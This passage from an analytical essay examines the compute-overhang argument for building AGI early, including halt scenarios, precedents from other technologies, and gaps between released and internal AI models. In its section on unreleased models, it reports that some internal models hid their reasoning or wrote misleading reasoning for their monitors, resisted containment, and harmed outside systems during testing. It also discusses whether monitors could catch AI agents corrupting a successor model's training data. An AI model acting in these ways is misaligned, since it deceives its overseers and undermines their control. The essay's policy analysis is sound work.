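A simple model shows how large the jump might be. Suppose every developer stops large training runs for two years and then starts again. If usable computing power grows 2.5-fold a year in the meantime, 2.5² = 6.25 times as much is available at the end. If researchers also go on improving their algorithms, so that a given amount of computing achieves six times as much each year, that contributes another 6² = 36. Developers could then train a model with

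6.25 × 36 = 225

times the effective compute of the last model before the halt. In other words, someone using the old algorithms would need 225 times as much computing to get the same result.

Both growth rates are illustrative. The first comes from *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, which estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The second comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025). *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) puts algorithmic gains at about 3.5-fold a year, which reduces the 225 to about 77. If installed capacity doubles every seven months, as in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026), and algorithms still improve sixfold a year,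 the figure rises to about 390. None of these numbers measures ability directly. A model with 225 times the effective compute is better, but not 225 times better, because each further improvement takes a larger multiple of compute than the one before.

The figure of 225 depends on two assumptions that matter even more than the growth rates. The first is that developers catch up completely as soon as the halt ends, but they might instead resume at their old pace from where they left off. The second is that chips and algorithms improve as quickly during the halt as before, but both might slow once the biggest customers stop buying.

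Suppose AI becomes dangerous at 3,375 times today's effective compute. Without a halt, developers would reach that level in three years at 15-fold growth a year (2.5 × 6). The table assumes that growth returns to 15-fold a year when the halt ends. "Half speed" means that two years of halt bring one ordinary year's progress in chips and algorithms.

| Scenario | Jump when the halt ends | Years until the dangerous level | Years with models stronger than today's |
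|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | None | 3 | 3 |
| Full catch-up, chips and algorithms at normal speed | 225-fold | 3 | 1 |
| Full catch-up, chips and algorithms at half speed | 15-fold | 4 | 2 |
| Full catch-up, chips at normal speed, algorithms at a standstill | 6.25-fold | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| No catch-up, growth resumes at the old rate | None | 5 | 3 |

The halt never makes the dangerous level arrive sooner. At worst, that level arrives on the same date, and researchers have had one year with the intermediate models instead of three. At best, they still have three years with those models, plus two extra years beforehand. The overhang argument fits best if danger instead begins at 100 times today's effective compute. Developers would then reach that level in about 20 months without a halt. With a halt and full catch-up, they would reach it after 24 months, but in a single step, with no intermediate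 models to learn from.

The possible jump also grows exponentially with the length of the halt. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic is delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. At 15-fold growth a year, a six-week delay creates an overhang of only about 1.4-fold, so the argument gives a developer almost no reason to avoid a delay of that length.

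### Whether developers would catch up

*Cruxes for overhang*, which Zach Stein-Perlman wrote in 2023 for the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, suggests considering how much weaker than GPT-4 a model trained with the same amount of compute in 2018 would have been. If it would have been only a little weaker, raw compute matters most, and developers could catch up quickly after a halt. If it would have been much weaker, developers also need the experience that comes from training each size in turn.

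Stein-Perlman expects the truth to lie somewhere in between. A developer will do better with a very large training run if it did one a tenth of the size the year before. Progress also leads to more progress, since better models speed up research and bring in revenue, investors, talented staff and useful data. A halt would interrupt this, which makes full catch-up less realistic.

*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an August 2023 post, extends the point to everything developers need. Developers who stopped large training runs would probably spend less on hardware, research and supporting software, and fewer people would enter the field. Many of these investments also have to happen in order, so working through the overhang after a halt might take almost as long as making the same progress without the halt. An overhang reduces the time available for safety work only if developers work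 through it faster than they would have made the same progress in an ordinary takeoff. If an ordinary takeoff and rebuilding after a halt would each take two years, safety researchers have the same amount of time in both cases.

One reader calculated a much larger jump. If chip performance per dollar and algorithmic efficiency each improve fourfold a year, and developers double their spending each year, a three-year halt would allow a training run with about 32,000 times the effective compute. The post's author replied that chip makers plan around expected demand and would be unlikely to invest as much if their largest customers stopped buying. Another reader thought most of the problem would remain, because any realistic government halt would cover only the largest training runs. Companies could still work on algorithms, and people would still want chips to run existing models.

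The second reader's point about scope has become more important since 2023. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) distinguishes a company that stops only its frontier training runs from one that also stops small-scale research into making models more capable. In the two-year model, the jump could be 225-fold in the first case and 6.25-fold in the second. Anyone who wants a halt but fears an overhang could therefore extend the halt to algorithmic research instead of giving up on it.

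Even some opponents of a pause don't expect a rebound after one. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter", a long slump in funding and interest, because investors are easily frightened and the momentum would be hard to restore. This would be a disaster in the view of wolajacy, who wants superintelligence built. But if the prediction is right, the compute overhang argument fails, because AI progress would resume more slowly after a pause.

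### What happened when other technologies stopped

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger searched for precedents in two collections of data on technological progress, one with 135 entries and the other with 21 case studies. Together they gave several hundred graphs. Heninger looked for cases where a steady trend paused for an outside reason, such as a war or a law, and then grew rapidly back towards its old path because inputs had kept improving during the pause.

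The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 with the Second World War and did not properly resume until 1963. Aircraft makers had developed jet engines in the meantime, and once somebody put one in a record-breaking car, speeds rose very quickly for two years. They still fell slightly short of the old trend, and then progress paused again. Few people spent much money on the record, so perhaps nobody had tried very hard to use jet engines earlier.

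Other apparent examples turned out to have different causes. The capacity of optical cables stalled and then caught up almost exactly as the theory would predict, but only because the next design needed three separate advances at once. Progress in particle accelerators also slowed and sped up as physicists exhausted one design and invented another. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, but Heninger could not find good figures for production costs before and after. People drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

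Heninger suggests several reasons why rebounds are rare. Governments seldom lift restrictions completely. American scientists halted recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, for example, then replaced the halt with strict guidelines, and the rules have remained tighter than they were before the halt. Investors and students lose interest in a technology that a government has just banned. An industry's suppliers improve their products more slowly when they lose an important customer. Racing cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, so the engines kept improving without them, whereas AI is a major part of the market for the chips it uses.

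This is fairly weak evidence against an AI overhang. The search found very few technologies that stopped for outside reasons and then became completely free to resume, so the theory has hardly been tested fairly. The comparison with suppliers is also weaker than it was in 2023, when a halt in training would have removed much of the reason to make AI chips. More than a billion people now use AI, so chip makers would still have an enormous market if training stopped. But the history does show that pauses do not normally lead to a rebound, and Heninger's conclusion that an overhang is plausible but should not be the default expectation still seems right.

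The danger of a halt also depends on how it ends. Stein-Perlman points out that an overhang does no harm while a limit remains in force and nobody can evade it. The danger comes when the limit expires on a fixed date, a court strikes it down, or a government abandons it for fear of a foreign rival. A limit that rises gradually would release the overhang in small amounts. According to Landymore, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed something similar on November 30, 2026. He called for limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, and said they could rise as confidence in safety measures grows. Altman evidently no longer considers the risk of an overhang a decisive reason against limiting AI.

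### How much algorithms depend on chips

The jump in the two-year model came mostly from algorithms, which contributed a factor of 36, compared with 6.25 from hardware. It therefore matters whether researchers can keep improving algorithms without ever more computing power. Whitfill and colleagues assume that they can't. Their model concerns the "time horizon" of AI agents, a measure from the evaluation group METR. It is the length of the software tasks, in terms of how long they take people, that an agent completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months. The model has two equations:

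Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is the compute used for training, A is a multiplier for better algorithms, and E is the compute used for experiments. β determines how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as algorithms improve, and λ determines how much additional experiments help. If experimental compute grows steadily, algorithms eventually improve at λ/β times its growth rate. Since the time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates over those years, their growth rates are proportional, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too.

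The researchers tested part of this on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share algorithms but differ in training compute. As the model predicts, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, with a similar slope in both families. A single shared slope explained about 91% of the variation, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model used its compute. The researchers don't consider this evidence decisive, because it comes from only two families and the trend flattens somewhat at the top.

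They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. On that path, AI agents reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. If the standard is 80% success instead of 50%, they reach it seven years later than under the simple trend.

Under these equations, the overhang is smaller if a halt also freezes experimental compute. Suppose β is 1, so that a fixed amount of experimenting adds the same amount to A each year. Algorithms that had been improving sixfold a year would then improve only about 4.6-fold over the two-year halt, and the possible jump would fall from 225-fold to about 29-fold. But a halt that covered only large training runs would free chips for experiments, and algorithms might improve faster than before.

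The model also assumes that chips are the only limit on algorithmic progress. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems do the research and improve themselves rapidly without more hardware. That was a convenient simplification in 2025, but it is harder to defend when AI does a growing share of the research at the leading companies. If AI systems can speed up progress on existing chips, using up spare computing power early will not guarantee a slow takeoff.

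### Altman's plan to build more chips

In February 2024, a year after Altman published his essay, news broke that he was talking to investors, including the United Arab Emirates, about raising up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. Critics saw a contradiction. If a large stock of computing power makes takeoff fast and dangerous, someone who wants a slow takeoff should not try to increase the supply so much. More chips would probably bring AGI sooner and make the takeoff faster. The *If Anyone Builds It* page on the subject concludes that the plan showed Altman's argument to be a "hollow" excuse.

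The best reply is that computing power forms an overhang only while nobody is using it for AI. If investors ignored AI for 20 years while the price of computing halved every two and a half years, computing would become 256 times cheaper, and the first person to discover a good method could scale it up almost immediately. If developers instead order chips for AI and use each batch as soon as it arrives, they see what each increase in scale does, fix what goes wrong and never build up an idle stock. On this view, Altman was proposing to speed up gradual progress.

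The reply accounts for the chip plan but drops part of the original argument. Altman had said that an early AGI would be safer because the compute overhang would be smaller, and the usual explanation is that the world would have fewer chips by then. All else equal, extra chip factories would probably mean more chips available to AGI. It makes little difference if those chips are already in use, because their owner can reassign them.

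Companies do move computing power around in this way. According to Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of an August interview, Altman said that OpenAI had given up its video generator Sora and its Atlas browser to concentrate scarce computing power and staff on general intelligence, scientific discovery and infrastructure.

Training also leaves a company with surplus chips, because it takes far more chips to train a model than to run one copy of it. A reader of *Cruxes for overhang* guessed that OpenAI used about 10,000 chips to train GPT-4 and needed about 8 to run it. On those figures, the training chips could run about 1,250 copies as soon as training ended. If the model were an AGI, its developer would suddenly have more than a thousand artificial researchers, no matter how early it built the model. *If Anyone Builds It* raises the same problem, and adds that even an AI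 too large to copy might design better algorithms and chips. There may be plenty of room for improvement, since a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a human body, including the brain, uses about as much as a large light bulb.

The chip plan is therefore good evidence that fear of an overhang did not determine OpenAI's decisions. It is much weaker evidence of whether that fear was justified, since people can make a sound argument and then ignore it.

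### The shortage of 2026 and a faster takeoff

There was something like an overhang when ChatGPT appeared in 2022. According to Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI, the industry was already making nearly 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, in factories that could easily switch to AI designs. Huge amounts of digital text were available for training, and most office work already took place on computers. The world's AI computing capacity has since grown about a thousandfold.

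By the second quarter of 2026 there was a shortage of computing power instead. AI agents can work for hours on a single request, and demand was growing faster than supply. The rental price of four-year-old H100 chips, which had been falling, began to rise sharply. One analyst expected AI to take more than half of the world's production of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, in 2026 and 69% in 2027. The conventional view is that by 2030 AI will be using most of the world's capacity to make advanced chips, and its computing power will no longer be able to grow at the current rate. OpenAI is in a relatively strong position because Altman pursued data-centre deals aggressively.

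Part of this fits Altman's argument, since developers have put the spare capacity of 2022 to use and a sudden thousandfold increase from here would be difficult. But that also weakens the case for hurrying now, because little idle capacity is left. The remaining source is computing power that companies could divert from other work.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way of slowing AI that depends on such diversion. Companies would disclose how they use their compute, have an independent auditor check the figures, and shift most of the compute they use to make models more capable towards serving customers and safety research. In their example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19%, while the share for customers rises from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that a cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an explosive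 acceleration of AI by about a year. The plan keeps chips in use but still creates an overhang, because the company in the example could more than triple its capabilities research almost immediately by returning to its old allocation. That is a real risk, though a small one compared with a 225-fold jump.

In February 2026, Sam Altman said that he expected "a faster takeoff than I originally thought" and that he found this stressful. He also said that OpenAI's internal technology was speeding up the company's research so much that AGI was "pretty close". He was speaking in New Delhi at Express Adda, an interview series run by the Indian Express newspaper group, alongside the India AI Impact Summit (Tech Newsday, *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close*, 2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"* places the takeoff remark at 38:45 in the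 video. The Indian Express group released the audio as Express Audio's *Sam Altman Unfiltered* (2026).

The remark doesn't refute the 2023 argument. Takeoff might have been faster still if OpenAI had waited, and the 2023 essay had predicted that the last stages would be quick even if the transition began slowly. Altman had already written in *The Gentle Singularity*, a 2025 essay, that the takeoff had started. Still, by the time of the remark, OpenAI and its rivals had spent three years building as fast as they could, and Altman had become less confident that an early AGI would bring the slow takeoff he had hoped for. His reason was that AI could speed up AI research, which may cause a fast takeoff even without an overhang of unused chips.

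### Whether an early start made coordination easier

The premise about coordination has held up better in one respect, since frontier AI still has few serious competitors. Second Thoughts counts five companies that could spend enough to develop a cutting-edge model, and thought in mid-2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were leading, with Chinese developers about eight months behind. But the number of competitors has stayed small mostly because frontier models have become so expensive. In 2023 it seemed plausible that waiting would let in more competitors.

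Having few competitors has not been enough to produce an agreement. In September 2026 the heads of several American AI companies called for a slowdown, and China described the idea as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States could slow down without losing its advantage, because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. If that is right, American companies could coordinate among themselves before China agreed. It would also weaken the common argument that the United States must hurry to protect a lead of a few months.

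### What the argument implies for release and secrecy

The compute overhang argument supports the fairly narrow conclusion that a long halt could lead to a dangerous jump if it covers only large training runs and ends abruptly. That is a good reason to design limits that loosen gradually and also cover research on algorithms. It is a much weaker reason to build AGI as soon as possible, because nobody knows how fully developers would catch up after a halt, and the takeoff might be fast for reasons unrelated to spare chips.

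The argument is also about when to train models, and has no direct bearing on who should use them. A company could train a new model every few months, study it closely and never sell access to it, and still use its chips just as much. Stein-Perlman notes that stopping deployment is different from stopping training, because developers can learn to build more powerful models without releasing any. Safety researchers could get most of what they need if companies gave them private access. Preparing society does seem to require wide use, but that is a separate argument about people's habits and institutions, not computing power. Release affects the overhang mainly through money, since paying customers help to finance more chips.

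The argument also does not settle whether to keep training methods secret. Stein-Perlman holds that the overhang problem does not apply to measures that slow the spread of ideas, because they do not hold back the company at the frontier. But they may still create an overhang for its rivals. If a company hides a method that makes training six times as efficient, a rival with the same number of chips could make a sixfold jump on the day it learns the method. Publishing the method immediately would spread the improvement more evenly, but it would also strengthen every rival straight away and could increase the number of companies that have to agree before anyone can slow down.

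## Gradual public exposure and the gap with unreleased models

Altman also argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that a gradual transition would give the public, policymakers and institutions time to understand what was happening, experience the benefits and drawbacks themselves, adjust the economy and put regulation in place while the stakes were fairly low. A developer can learn a lot by testing a model privately, but that doesn't let people outside the company experience the model or adapt to it. A school, for example, can't revise its exams to cope with a model its teachers have never seen.

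### When small steps help

Splitting a large change into small steps reduces the total damage only if damage grows more than proportionally with the size of the step. Suppose a step of size s causes s² units of damage. One step of size 10 causes 100 units, while ten steps of size 1 cause 10 in total. If damage were proportional to size, both routes would cause the same amount. Nobody has measured the real relationship, but it's plausible that large steps cause disproportionate damage. People can usually repair one institution while relying on the others, and that gets much harder if employers, schools, courts and security teams all have to change at once.

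People also need to finish adapting to one step before the next arrives. If they need six months for each step and developers release a new one every three months, then after ten steps people have adapted to only five. Lawmakers adapt even more slowly. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, by which time OpenAI had gone from GPT-3 to GPT-5.

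Finally, the released models have to be close to the strongest that exist. A developer could release a slightly better model every few months while its private models pulled further ahead. The public would still face a sudden jump when the private abilities got out through a release, a theft or a rival's discovery.

How people get access also matters. OpenAI had sold access to GPT-3 since 2020, but most people outside the technology industry took little notice until ChatGPT offered them a free chat window. In *AI for self empowerment* (2026), OpenAI recalls being shocked by how quickly people adopted ChatGPT and how creatively they used it. This supports Altman's view that people have to try AI for themselves, and is a reason to release a mass product as well as an API.

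But people can get used to a risk without doing anything about it. If each model is only a little stronger than the last, there may never be an obvious moment to object. A series of harmless releases can also make the next one look safer than it is. According to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, Altman said in an interview in early September 2026 that "it has all gone quite well so far," but that the challenge gets harder as models become more capable.

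### Three gaps called capability overhang

People use the term "capability overhang" for three different gaps, none of which is the compute overhang of unused chips.

One gap is between what a model can do and what anyone has yet got it to do. In 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems, and the accuracy of one of OpenAI's models rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. The weights hadn't changed, so the model already had the ability, and OpenAI had been selling access to it without knowing how well it could do. Wide release helps to uncover such abilities because many people try different things. OpenAI itself writes that it takes a community of people exploring the tools to find new uses. The same community can also find harmful uses that the developer missed.

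The term can also mean the release gap between internal and public models. The developer knows about the internal models' abilities and may use them every day, but the public can't use them.

In January 2026, OpenAI used the term "capability overhang" for the gap between what public models can do and what people do with them. *AI for self empowerment* defines it by the value that people, businesses and countries get from AI. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), published three days later, defines it by how typical users use the tools. The two definitions can give different results, since somebody can use a model heavily and get little value from it.

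Releasing a stronger model immediately narrows the release gap, but it widens the usage gap, at least until people change their habits, and probably adds some undiscovered abilities. A company can therefore keep its strongest models private and still truthfully say it is worried about the capability overhang, because it may mean that customers underuse the models it already sells.

### How OpenAI measured the usage gap

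OpenAI measured how much reasoning people asked of ChatGPT by counting the reasoning tokens ChatGPT generated for each user in a month, since models usually write longer reasoning traces for harder questions. It called these tokens "thinking capabilities". It compared only Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month and all have access to the reasoning models.

A subscriber at the 95th percentile of use generated seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber. Heavy users also asked for almost three times as much reasoning per message. If the same people were at the top on both measures, they would have sent a little over twice as many messages. OpenAI employees averaged 15 times the median subscriber's total, even without counting their use of the API or the coding tool Codex.

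OpenAI then compared more than 70 countries and found that the leading ones used three times as much reasoning per subscriber as the lagging ones. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages, which may reflect who subscribes there rather than the population as a whole. OpenAI acknowledges that $20 is a larger share of income in poorer countries, so people who pay it there may be unusually keen users. The differences also varied by task. Users in Singapore, which led in coding, sent more than three times as many coding messages per person as those in a typical country, while users in the leading countries for information and creative media sent only 46% more.

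These figures show that some people use ChatGPT much more deeply than others, but they don't measure how far people in general fall short of what the models can do, because the calculation leaves out the models' abilities. If OpenAI released a model that was twice as good and everyone used it as before, the gap between ability and use would grow, but the sevenfold ratio would stay the same. The ratio would also stay the same if everyone doubled their use. OpenAI concedes that the measure is an imperfect proxy because it doesn't capture the most the tools can do.

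The figures are an even weaker measure of risk. A thousand reasoning tokens could go into a tax return or a search for security flaws. A person who has become emotionally dependent on a chatbot may generate very few, because the conversations need little reasoning. People can also adapt to AI without using it. A bank clerk who has learned to distrust a familiar voice on the phone is better prepared for voice cloning than a programmer who generates millions of tokens a month but has never thought about fraud.

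The ratio also doesn't show that heavy use makes people more productive. OpenAI cites a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time. But those workers may use the features because the features suit their jobs. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* raises a similar objection to OpenAI's concern that 19% of ChatGPT Enterprise users have never used data analysis, since some of them may have no data to analyse. The article adds that people in a country with low figures may be using other companies' models, use that OpenAI can't see, and that OpenAI would benefit most from greater use.

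The analyst Benedict Evans, quoted by Willison (2026), gives a more commercial explanation. He argues that ChatGPT hasn't changed the lives of people who open it only once or twice a week and have no use for it on most days. Talk of a capability gap then looks like "a way to avoid saying that you don't have clear product-market fit" (a product that meets a strong demand). Evans sees OpenAI's move into advertising partly as a way to offer its most expensive models to the 90% or more of users who don't pay, in the hope that they will use ChatGPT more.

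OpenAI and Evans disagree about the cause of the same behaviour. Training should raise people's use and keep it up if they lack skill, but their use should fall back after the training if they lack a need. OpenAI's figures compare users at one time, so they can't show which explanation is right. Both are probably right about some users.

The remedies OpenAI offers also fit both explanations. George Osborne, the former British chancellor, runs OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme for governments. In *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026), he warns that a few countries could pull so far ahead that the others would find it hard to catch up, and offers governments help with education, health, skills and other areas. Some of this is preparation in the sense Altman meant in 2023, particularly the offer to help governments protect people against scams and cybercrime, but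 most of it would get more people to use OpenAI's products. In 2023, adaptation included time to regulate AI and possibly to decide against some uses of it, whereas in the January 2026 documents the main problem is that people don't use AI enough.

### The release gap in 2026

The release gap matters more for safety, but the evidence is patchy because developers choose what to disclose. In August 2026, Anthropic, the rival company that makes the Claude models, described two unreleased successors to Claude Mythos 5, then the strongest model it had announced. Its staff were heavily using the stronger successor, Model 2, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026), reports that Anthropic had no plan to release Model 2, and cites capability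 scores of 161.29 for Mythos 5 and 162.79 for Model 2. This 1.5-point gap was small, less than Mythos 5's improvement over its predecessor, Mythos Preview.

By December the gap may have been larger. Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI, estimated that Anthropic's internal models were about 1.7 months ahead of its public ones, according to *Welcome to December 6, 2026* (Wissner-Gross, 2026). The same newsletter gives an outsider's reading of 186.3 for an internal Claude and 179.4 for the public Claude Fable 5.2. If those scores are on the same scale as the ones from August, the gap grew from 1.5 points to 6.9.

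A delay of 1.7 months is short. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it in March 2023, so the public was further behind in time then. But AI now progresses more in a month, and the gap in ability between released and unreleased models depends on both the delay and the speed of progress. A simple calculation shows this, using the same illustrative 15-fold yearly growth in effective compute as the example of a two-year halt.

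| Delay before release | Gap at 15-fold growth a year | Gap if progress is twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 months | 1.5-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 3 months | 2-fold | 3.9-fold |
| 7 months | 4.9-fold | 24-fold |

"Twice as fast" means that two years of progress happen in one, which makes growth 225-fold a year. Anthropic said in August that AI had noticeably sped up the company's research and development, though by less than a factor of two, according to 新智元. If AI research reaches double speed, a developer would have to halve its delays to keep the release gap the same.

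Outsiders can now see part of the gap more directly. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published a curve showing how well Anthropic's models predict text after the first stage of training, following a similar disclosure by OpenAI. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that this measure does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Two models with the same score could therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

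A release gap leaves the public behind and gives the developer an advantage. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's work on Codex, wrote that Astra was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available. Sottiaux's team became so much more productive that it brought some of its plans forward by six months. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes the post and describes the leading companies as living in the future for a while. OpenAI earns money by releasing a model, but it also has a commercial reason to use the model alone for a few months first.

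Governments can also widen the gap. In June 2026, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the Trump administration wanted the company to offer GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners, with the government approving each customer's access. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The request came out of talks with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and reflected concern about how the model could be misused.

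A staggered release can be a good way to adapt. If a model is good at finding security flaws, the people who run hospitals and power grids should get it early enough to fix those flaws before criminals can use it. But only those with early access get to prepare, and everyone else faces a larger jump in capability later. The blog post *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* raises the concern that the restrictions also serve as marketing, since a government's belief that a product is too powerful to sell is very effective advertising. This is a fair concern about how companies talk about their models, but it isn't evidence that the models are harmless.

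By autumn, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were arguing for longer delays. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to report that many no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. The sources described these models as far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some of the most advanced hid their reasoning or wrote misleading reasoning for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

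Unreleased models could be "far more powerful" with a lead of only 1.7 months if progress is fast enough, and some of the internal results were extraordinary. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. Neither the sources' description nor Patel's estimate measures the gap precisely, because the sources were anonymous and worried, and the estimate covers only one company.

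OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Altman had similarly told Axios in September that he expected progress on alignment and safety to set the pace from then on, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that month. But safety standards that delay only the release will widen the release gap, because the developer can keep using and improving the model in the meantime. Withholding release also does not remove the public's exposure, since AI agents under test have already harmed computer systems outside the companies testing them. Anthropic acknowledged to Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

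### Patel's 90-day rule

Under one proposal, a developer that delayed releasing a model would also have to delay using it to build the next one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), outlines legislation that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build stronger successors. He suggests a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a developer may use a new model to help build a better one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would add that the public must be able to use the model during the wait. A developer could then take as long as it liked to test a new model and build safeguards, but it would have to release the model and wait at least 90 days before using it to develop the next one.

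Patel expects the release gap to grow without such a rule. Releasing a model takes a lot of work that doesn't speed up AI research, such as building filters and user interfaces, dealing with lawyers and cloud companies, and teaching the model to make slides and animated videos. Releases may also become unpopular if each one threatens the jobs of another group of office workers, and a company could avoid that anger by keeping its best models to itself.

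Customers may matter less to AI companies. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes Patel, who cites a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness. By the letter's estimates, Anthropic itself accounts for roughly a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year, and more than 70% of Anthropic's computing power goes to training, experiments and its own use of Claude. Patel concludes that AI companies will eventually gain more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling their current models.

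The rule would slow developers most when progress was fastest. Suppose each model helps build the next, and each generation takes six months. A three-month wait would lengthen the cycle by half, to nine months. If AI shortened the work to one month, the same wait would make the cycle four times as long. The public would also have at least three months with each generation before the developer could use it to build the next.

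Patel answers the objection that some models are too dangerous to release by arguing that a company that can't trust its model with the public should trust it even less to build a more powerful successor. If monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a biological weapon, they are unlikely to catch a group of AI agents secretly corrupting the next model's training data. Patel therefore regards the problems a developer must solve before public release as a subset of those it must solve before letting the model do AI research.

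Patel's argument is well supported for models that pursue aims of their own. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly considers catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models less likely to come from outside use than from use inside the company. The argument is weaker for misuse. A few hundred vetted researchers could safely use a model that faithfully does what it is told but is easy to trick, but among a billion users there would be some who wanted a weapon. The developer would need much stronger defences against trickery for the public than for its staff, so the problems of public release are not quite a subset of the problems of internal use. Patel's argument is therefore stronger if the employees who spoke to Mills mainly fear losing control of the models than if they mainly fear what users would do with them.

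Another worry is that hostile states could use the released models to speed up their own AI research while American companies had to wait. Patel suggests that public versions might refuse to do frontier AI research. This would help, but it would also weaken the test, because ninety days of public requests for things like recipes, legal advice and software would reveal almost nothing about how a model behaves when it designs another AI, which is the task the rule is meant to make safer.

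AdamYedidia found the essay largely persuasive but doubts that a public period without incident would be strong evidence that a model could safely build its successor. The doubt is reasonable even without restrictions on research. A model with hidden aims might behave well until the stakes were higher, so good behavior in public couldn't show that it was safe, though a public period could still expose problems.

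The rule would also be hard to define and enforce. Employees use internal models to write code, generate training data and check each other's work, and all of this could count as building a successor. Lawmakers would have to decide how much a model can change before it counts as a new one, and whether safety research is exempt. The evaluators in Amodei's plan, who would have access like that of employees, could check some of this. Governments might also be reluctant to require releases, because each one would give rivals a chance to copy some of the model's abilities.

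These problems mostly limit the rule's value as a safety test. The case for it as a way to help the public adapt is stronger. Legislators and voters would see what the companies' models could do before the companies used them to develop more advanced ones, and a developer would have to share the benefits of its best model before using it for research.

### Releasing nothing until superintelligence

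Safe Superintelligence took the opposite approach and planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, started the company in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The founders wanted to protect their research from commercial pressure and the distractions of product cycles. Within three months, investors had invested $1 billion in the company.

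The plan avoids several problems of OpenAI's approach. A company that hasn't released any models can't harm users with them, has no quarterly launches to rush, and gives rivals nothing to copy. Keeping its methods secret is also easier to defend when it isn't selling the results. But the public would go from seeing none of the company's models to living with a superintelligence in one step. The company would also have to get its most dangerous system right without having learned from how people used its weaker ones.

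The effect of Safe Superintelligence keeping its models private depends on whether it is ahead of other companies. As long as others sell models at least as strong, people can adapt to those, and its decision makes little difference. If it took a large lead, nobody outside the company would have had any practice with systems like its own.

In an interview with Patel in November 2025, Sutskever said that he now placed more importance on deploying AI incrementally and in advance. He argued that very powerful AI is hard to imagine, and that reading an essay about it has much less effect than seeing it work. He also expected that once AI began to feel powerful, AI companies would become far more cautious, and governments and the public would want to act. He had not given up on going straight to superintelligence, but thought that long timelines or the value of having powerful AI out in the world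 might change the plan. He said that the release would be gradual even on the direct route.

His prediction about caution has held up fairly well. In 2026 the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown, and some of their employees wanted to stop training new models. But many of those employees were alarmed by models that the public has never used. Seeing powerful AI seems to change people's minds, and so far the people who have seen the most of it work at the companies building it.

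## When withholding a method reduces risk

People can use a model and adapt to it without knowing how to build it, so releasing a model and publishing its training methods are separate decisions. OpenAI has given several reasons for keeping its methods secret, including safety. Safety is a good reason to hide some methods, mainly because careless rivals could use them to build dangerous models, but it is a poor reason to hide details such as how much computing a model took to train.

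### OpenAI's reasons, from 2016 to 2026

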